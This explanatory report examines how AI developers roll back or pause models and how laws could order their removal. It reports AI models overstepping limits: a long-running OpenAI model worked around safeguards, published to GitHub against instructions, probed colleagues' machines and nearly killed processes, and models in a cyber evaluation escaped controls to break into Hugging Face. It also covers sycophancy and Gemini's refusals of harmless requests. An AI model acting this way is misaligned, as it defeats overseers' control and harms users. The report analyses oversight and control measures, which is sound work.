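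The new prompt reduced much of the harm, according to OpenAI, but it could not change the trained weights, which still made flattering answers more likely. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a question-and-answer session reported by VentureBeat that system prompts were too blunt to reliably produce subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. A model strictly instructed not to flatter may refuse to praise good work or start needless arguments. Jang said that OpenAI's earlier efforts to reduce false statements had produced models that hedged compulsively.

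Restoring the older snapshot removed everything that training had added since, including causes that OpenAI had not yet identified. This is a major advantage in an emergency. On Monday, the company's teams could begin the rollback while they were still working out which ingredient of HH was to blame. However, a rollback also removes improvements, and Altman thought the recent updates had "some very good parts".

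### How to restore an earlier version

OpenAI has not published a manual for rollbacks, but its experience and the usual practice of large online services suggest a procedure:

1. **Keep the last good version ready to run.** The developer needs more than the saved weights. It also needs the matching system prompt, classifier settings and surrounding software, and enough computers to serve everybody.
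2. **Check that the older version lacks the fault.** Staff can run the prompts from users' complaints on both versions and compare the answers. If the older one has the fault too, they can try a still earlier one or add other protections.
3. **Move users across in steps.** The developer starts with a small share of requests and increases it as long as nothing breaks.
4. **Watch for new problems.** While both versions are running, staff can compare their crashes, delays, safety flags and complaints, and halt the switch if the older version does badly.
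5. **Tell users.** They need to know what changed and when, and which earlier answers they may want to check again.

OpenAI's full rollback took around 24 hours, which the company said was to "manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment". It did not elaborate, but the general reasons for caution are well known. A large model must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips before it can answer anything, so a computer is out of service while it switches versions. If every computer switched at once, the whole service would stop. The older version may also be incompatible with changes made since it last ran. For example, the April update altered when GPT-4o saved memories about its users, so the restored version may have had to work with memories saved by the updated version.

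Suppose a computer needs 10 minutes to load the older version, and the developer moves 5% of its computers at a time and watches each group for an hour. The 20 steps would take 20 × 70 = 1,400 minutes, or just over 23 hours. Four steps, to 1%, 10%, 40% and 100%, would take under five hours, but the last step would move 60% of the service at once. A developer facing a dangerous fault might accept that risk. In OpenAI's case, the new system prompt was already limiting the damage, which made a slower rollback easier to justify.

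The weakest part of OpenAI's response was probably its communication with users. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, OpenAI described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later, it announced in a new entry that it had reverted the update because of sycophancy. Georgetown Law asked whether and how the company had told affected users that their conversations might have validated doubts, fuelled anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine on Saturday with ChatGPT's approval would not have learned from Tuesday's reversion that the advice was unreliable, unless they asked again or followed the news.

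### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI restored an update from 27 March, known internally as GG, which it described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding.

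An even older version might also have had the fault. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG came out at the end of that month, so some of those conversations may have been with its predecessor.

OpenAI was poorly equipped to compare the versions because its launch reviews did not yet include a sycophancy test. GG looked restrained compared with HH. Within days, Steven Adler, who had previously led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what sycophancy tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

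Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in remarks quoted by VentureBeat that people had noticed the flattery only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that flattery by later models would be harder to detect. GG's flattery wasn't subtle either, but it was milder than HH's and provoked far less protest. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

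A developer can guard against this by treating the restored version as temporary. It can keep a corrective system prompt in place, build the missing test, and run it on several old versions before deciding which to keep. The results might show that a slightly less capable model is worth using for a few weeks.

### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

In its longer post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

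Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises. The company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Evidence since then has been mixed.

Monitoring did catch another faulty update quickly. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. A loss of quality can be harder to spot. On 10 January 2026, while shortening some of GPT-5.2's thinking times, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too. It restored the setting 25 days later.

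The models also improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-safety group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. MIT researchers found significant improvement in simulated crises, but continued weakness when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These comparisons are good evidence that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but weaker evidence about the effect of OpenAI's new review process, because GPT-5 was a new model that differed in many other ways.

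In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly over its honesty, even though the model performed well. This is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its launch.

OpenAI has been less consistent about explaining limitations. Its release notes listed known problems with a voice update in June 2025, including unexpected changes of tone and pitch. The notes on updates to its Instant models in February, March and May 2026 described improvements in style and tone but listed no known problems, although the promise covered such subtle personality changes.

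Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily active users was close to the measure that had made HH look like a success.

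### Later findings and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Most of the reporting concerns the spring and summer of 2025, so these cases should not all be attributed to the few days when HH was in use. OpenAI could not have counted them at the time because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

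When OpenAI did look, after GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT had made worse, since some would have been ill anyway.

Families have since filed lawsuits, whose claims remain allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations but did not apply it to conversations about self-harm. Raine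 had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH was released to the public.

In November 2025, seven more suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The plaintiffs represented six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report. These claims concern GPT-4o's original design and release in 2024, which rolling back to a later version could not have corrected.

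Other plaintiffs describe harm that came after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

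One recent complaint closely resembles the medication examples from April 2025. The parents of Bowen Wan, who later died, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. If the states are right, the flattery was part of a business strategy, whereas OpenAI has described it as an unintended result of training. The company's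 internal records on HH, and on the choice of GG to replace it, could help a court decide between the two explanations.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after bringing it back in August 2025 when users protested. Lawsuits over the model have continued. California courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, and in December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported.

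## Switching off a model or feature with no safe earlier version

OpenAI could go back to an older version of GPT-4o, though that version also flattered people. Sometimes going back would not help, or the developer cannot tell whether it would.

### When an older version does not help

The fault may come from a new feature that earlier versions lacked. If a company adds image generation to its chatbot and the images turn out badly, restoring the previous version would remove that feature along with every other improvement made since. It makes more sense to disable image generation alone.

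The older version may also share the fault. Every language model sometimes produces confident falsehoods. If one model's output attributes a made-up crime to a real person, its predecessor's may well do the same to someone else.

The developer may not know the cause of a fault, which could lie in the weights, the system prompt or the surrounding software. Running the prompts that triggered the fault on the older version may not show whether that version has it too, because a problem that appears only after hours of work will not show up in a test of a few minutes.

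When there is no safe earlier version, the developer has to disable a feature, narrow access or stop the model. Disabling works well if the feature is a separate component. Many chatbots send requests for pictures to a separate image model, and the developer can cut that connection. An ability trained into the model's weights can't be disconnected this way, but the developer can withhold what the model needs to use it, such as tools, internet access or time. Narrowing access helps if the danger depends on who is using the model and for what. If the fault is serious and nobody knows which of these measures would contain it, the remaining option is to stop the model.

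### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it internally, where it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then allowed limited use again.

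The problem was the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out of its sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach.

Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts will succeed about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 will succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A restriction that held in every test of the older models could therefore fail against the new one, even if its individual attempts are no better.

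In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants were supposed to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The entry's idea was a harmless improvement in training, but pausing the model could not withdraw it.

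In another case, the model tried to solve a problem by obtaining private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it worked around the safeguard and told the user it was doing so. Many of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the model while it worked on the fault. Staff could have gone back to an earlier model, which would probably have stopped at the first obstacle, but the earlier models could not do the long tasks OpenAI had made this one for. A limit on session length would have had the same drawback.

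### What OpenAI changed before restoring access

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, with tasks closer in length and kind to the model's real work. The company found that when models improved on these tests, they also behaved more safely in actual use.

It also trained the model further. Its models had become worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and training the model to remember them kept it aligned over longer tasks.

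A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including the monitor's interventions. However, the user who decides whether to continue is also the person who most wants the task finished. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI later adopted for training and testing also involves the safety and security teams.

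To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Rating that miss as low severity seems generous, since only luck prevented the damage.

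The replay was also a fairly easy test. OpenAI already knew about these situations when it designed the safeguards. The model's behavior is also somewhat random, so it did not always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI could have made the test harder by setting some of the incidents aside until the safeguards were finished, then checking whether the safeguards caught those too.

By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not give. With 3,000 sessions, for example, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,000. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was adjusting them to interrupt people less.

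In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour, but argued that the model it restored was still badly misaligned. In thezvi's view, the monitor catches attempts to break the rules but does not remove the model's inclination to make them. Forgetfulness is also an unconvincing explanation, because the model openly described what it was circumventing. An employer would dismiss a person who kept doing this, and thezvi suggested that OpenAI should perhaps treat the training run as a failure and start again. Otherwise, it might fix one symptom after another and risk teaching the model to hide the problem.

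The replay does not resolve this objection, because OpenAI reported how well the safeguards caught misbehaviour but not whether the model attempted it less often. The number of attempts per session before and after the extra training would be much better evidence. Starting again might not fix the problem either, since a new model trained to be equally persistent could pick up the same habit. The case for limited use is reasonable as long as the monitor sees nearly everything and the model can do little damage in the meantime. The case for a public release would be much weaker.

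### Pausing research after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that the most active was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had no plans to release. Going back to an older model would not have fixed the weaknesses in the research computers, and another capable model might also have found them.

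OpenAI therefore paused runs of its frontier (most advanced) models in its research clusters if those runs could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. The pause did not cover runs that only produced text, without tools or the ability to execute code.

The company fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

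Over the following weeks, OpenAI wrote stricter requirements for research on frontier models. Workloads that run model-written code must have a stronger sandbox. Networks should have enough separate barriers that one break-in does not open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced programs' permanent permissions, and began using its own models to run continuous simulated attacks on the barriers.

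Reviewing workloads case by case is slow, but it lets low-risk work restart early and prevents unsafe runs from restarting just because they belong to important projects. Reviewers need a complete list of workloads so that they don't miss any runs.

In August OpenAI added more pauses because of Astra, its next major model. Axios reports that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so the pauses were partly a response to what it might be able to do. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical level of hacking ability. That is a firmer commitment than OpenAI has made about withdrawing models already in public use.

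| Start of pause | What OpenAI stopped | Position or condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, after the attack | Frontier models in research clusters, if a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Individual review; some runs resumed under new controls |
| 7 August | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Many workloads still paused on 18 August, awaiting a move to safer systems |
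| Summer 2026, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research systems and widened monitoring |
| Still on hold on 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs had to provide more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI had to confirm a repair and test the system further |

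OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which made sense because it needed that research to judge whether the larger runs could go ahead. Customers were much less affected because work on public products continued, according to Fortune. OpenAI did not publish the total cost, but experts told the magazine that the computing for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million by itself.

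The new controls soon failed in one respect. On 20 September, an agent whose training task involved searching a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the agent's access.

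日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Either the alert was not classed as most serious, or the response missed the deadline in the 30-minute rule. A quicker decision could have saved hours, whereas better detectors would have saved a few minutes at most.

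OpenAI then extended the pause from that run to all its most capable models, because they might have been able to use the same gap. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) treats the incident as evidence that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. By the time the pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI had investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

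### What the November post added

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these changes together to describe how the company handles a model from training to public release. It divides the process into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

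OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm. When employees use a model, it runs outside the sandbox and can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can detect its unsafe actions. Some tests replay records of real coding work, much as OpenAI did with its long-running model. After a public release, the company also investigates misuse across several accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show.

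OpenAI's *Control Room* also describes a stronger off switch, a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Scientists write many different programs to run models, and some may lack a working stop function. The Control Room system halts output in the shared software that serves the models, so it does not depend on the researcher's program.

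If Control Room itself breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output. Train brakes that come on when the driver lets go of a handle work on the same principle. A fault in the safety system can interrupt harmless research, but without this design a model could keep running when nobody can stop it. A delay of up to 35 seconds remains because computers store their permission to run a model for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

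The post also adds to the ways outsiders might learn of a failure, because any employee can propose an incident for publication and an internal Safety Advisory Group resolves disagreements. But OpenAI still chooses what to publish, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

### Grok, Gemini and Gemma

When a fault has become public, companies have usually switched off a single feature or point of access rather than the whole model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disabled the automated account through which its Grok model answers people on the social network X. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, and later removed its Gemma models from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. The companies explained most of what happened in their own statements.

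| | Grok, July 2025 | Gemini images, 2024 | Gemma, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | Historically false pictures of people, and refusals of ordinary requests | A false criminal allegation against a US senator |
| What the company switched off | Grok's replies on X | Pictures of people | Access through AI Studio |
| What stayed available | Grok's separate chatbot | Gemini's other functions | Access for developers through Google's programming interface |
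| Duration | About four days | About six months | Google gave no end date |
| Change before return | New instructions and restructured software | A new image model, more testing and narrower access | Google announced no condition for a return |

The problem with Grok's account began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. In its apology of 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for the account. These included not worrying about offending politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post being answered. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok often gave extremist replies. The instructions were live for about 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the account until mid-afternoon.

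xAI found that the fault was independent of the underlying model, so reverting to an older one would not have helped. Staff identified the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the answers. They then deleted the obsolete code, restructured the surrounding system and promised to publish the new system prompt. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, while the account was off.

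The bad answers also affected xAI's new model, Grok 4. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a widely shared joke. Within days, xAI found that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the joke and sometimes repeated it, so the company had to change the new model's instructions too. Grok's next major scandal, over sexualised images in January 2026, had a different cause and involved several governments.

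In February 2024, a Google Gemini image feature that was only three weeks old produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, among other historical errors. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The two faults needed different corrections, so a simple instruction to show less variety, or to refuse less, would not have fixed both.

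Google paused the generation of pictures of people on 22 February. A few days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. Google began restoring it at the end of August, with a new image model called Imagen 3. The feature was offered first to paying users, in English, and excluded realistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children. Because the pause affected only one kind of picture, Google could wait for a better model. The delay suggests that a company's first estimate of repair time is unreliable when the repair involves a model's judgement.

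Restricting access to a model can leave the model itself largely unchanged, as happened with Gemma. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her and cited links that did not support it. She asked Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying that it had built the models for developers and that non-developers had been using them there to ask factual questions.

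Removing the public page probably reduced how many people mistook Gemma's fabrications for facts. But Google did not announce a change to the weights, and developers using the API or people running downloaded copies could still have received the same false answer to the same question. The removal addressed the problem as Google described it, which was that the wrong people were using the model. Blackburn had complained about the model's output, and addressing that would have required better training, a filter on allegations against real people, or a much wider shutdown.

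## Laws that let a government order a model off the market

Senator Blackburn could ask Google to shut Gemma down, but she had no power to force it to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had that kind of power over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent law. Its government used export control law when it ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Several bills in Congress would create a power designed for AI models.

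### How the EU can have a model removed

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. It sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide these models.

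| Step | What the Commission needs | What the provider faces |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose, but no evidence of a fault | Handing over technical documents and test results |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to judge whether the provider is complying, or a systemic risk to investigate | Tests by the AI Office or outside experts, who can ask for access to the model and its source code |
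| Structured dialogue (optional) | No particular evidence | Talks, in which it can offer commitments |
| Measures (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate", with a further test for some measures | Changing, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |

An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists may lead to an evaluation of a model's systemic risk. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access to the model, and again before it requests measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, if evaluators found a model too helpful with questions about pathogens, its provider might promise a stricter classifier and monthly test results, and the model would stay on sale. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power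 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* is looser. The Commission can ask for mitigation measures only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it only has to meet the article's general test. On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence to remove a model than to have its safeguards improved. The EU's courts would probably reject that reading, because EU institutions may not go further than their aim requires, so removing a model would be hard to defend if a stricter classifier would have been enough.

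Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that refuses if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so a provider willing to pay the fine could keep the model running while the dispute continued.

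### The provider's right to a hearing

Article 94 of the EU AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives providers the same rights as companies whose products face removal under EU product safety rules. Those rights are set out in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. It must then give the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it.

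OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, noticed the fault and finished rolling it back in less than a week, under half of the ten-working-day wait. If a fault is too urgent for that wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Article 93 has no provision for interim measures like the one the Commission has for online platforms under the Digital Services Act, so this exception is the closest equivalent to an emergency order. A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

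### What "withdrawal" and "recall" mean for a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

The distinction between withdrawal and recall is less useful for a hosted model, which never leaves its provider's computers. Refusing new customers would be a withdrawal and cutting off existing ones would be a recall, but the provider can do both by changing the same settings. A recall also affects much more than it would for one finished product, because it stops every service that other companies have built on the model.

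Another problem with the definition of recall is that it refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that under the Act excludes people who use a chatbot privately at home. The Commission would presumably still expect a recall to cut off home users, since otherwise most ChatGPT users could keep using it. The Commission could avoid a dispute over the definition by specifying exactly what it wants the provider to disable.

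Article 93 also applies to models on the market, so it would be difficult to use against a model that a company runs only for its own research, like the one that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

### How the Commission may use its powers

The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds it difficult to predict how the AI Office will act. The Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are less formal than the steps in the Act, and it may use its formal powers if the dialogues fail. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

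Christoph uses the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Its rules for very large platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team handling these cases had more staff than the AI Office, whose unit for the riskiest models is small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office can request documents quickly, but testing a model well enough to justify removing it is slow, and few outside experts can help.

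### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents but does not authorise any official to order a shutdown. It has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws that New York and Illinois have passed also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

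Even the duty to report incidents is limited. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws, unlike an early federal draft, include actual harm in their definition of an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

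California came close to a stronger law in 2024. Before training began, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and any modified copies, but only where the developer still controlled them. Developers would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models. The bill would not have given any official a general power to order a shutdown.

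Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were put to risky uses, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

A state can also go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. In such a case, a judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, if the law behind the claim allows one. A full trial can take years. A preliminary injunction is much quicker, but the state has to persuade the judge that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting, which is hard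 when the company holds most of the evidence.

### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judged that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three is law, and neither is a draft that Anthropic circulated and *Politico* published in October.

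| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk", which at first needs only a preliminary determination | Immediately in an emergency, otherwise after a warning and a chance to fix the fault |
| MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator | Evaluations by independent organisations | Before release, since each advanced model needs approval |
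| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Emergency orders almost as soon as the bill becomes law; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | After the government has made its case to the court |

The three bills differ most in how the government would get its evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, so they might already know a model well when something went wrong. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December, relies on independent organisations, but a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before earning any money from a new model. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July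 text, an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

A fifth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security. Like SB 1047, it would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department could order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

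### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out an emergency procedure in detail. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The original was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model. An order could cover the whole model, or only certain users, uses or ways of accessing it. It could also apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would not need their agreement.

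The evidence would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape control. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, because any harm was spread over many separate conversations. The EU's idea of systemic risk is vaguer and might cover it.

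The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the disaster itself does not have to be imminent. If a model could help someone build a weapon over the next two years, the risk is arguably present today. A Secretary could use this reading to act early, though a developer would contest it.

An order would go through two stages:

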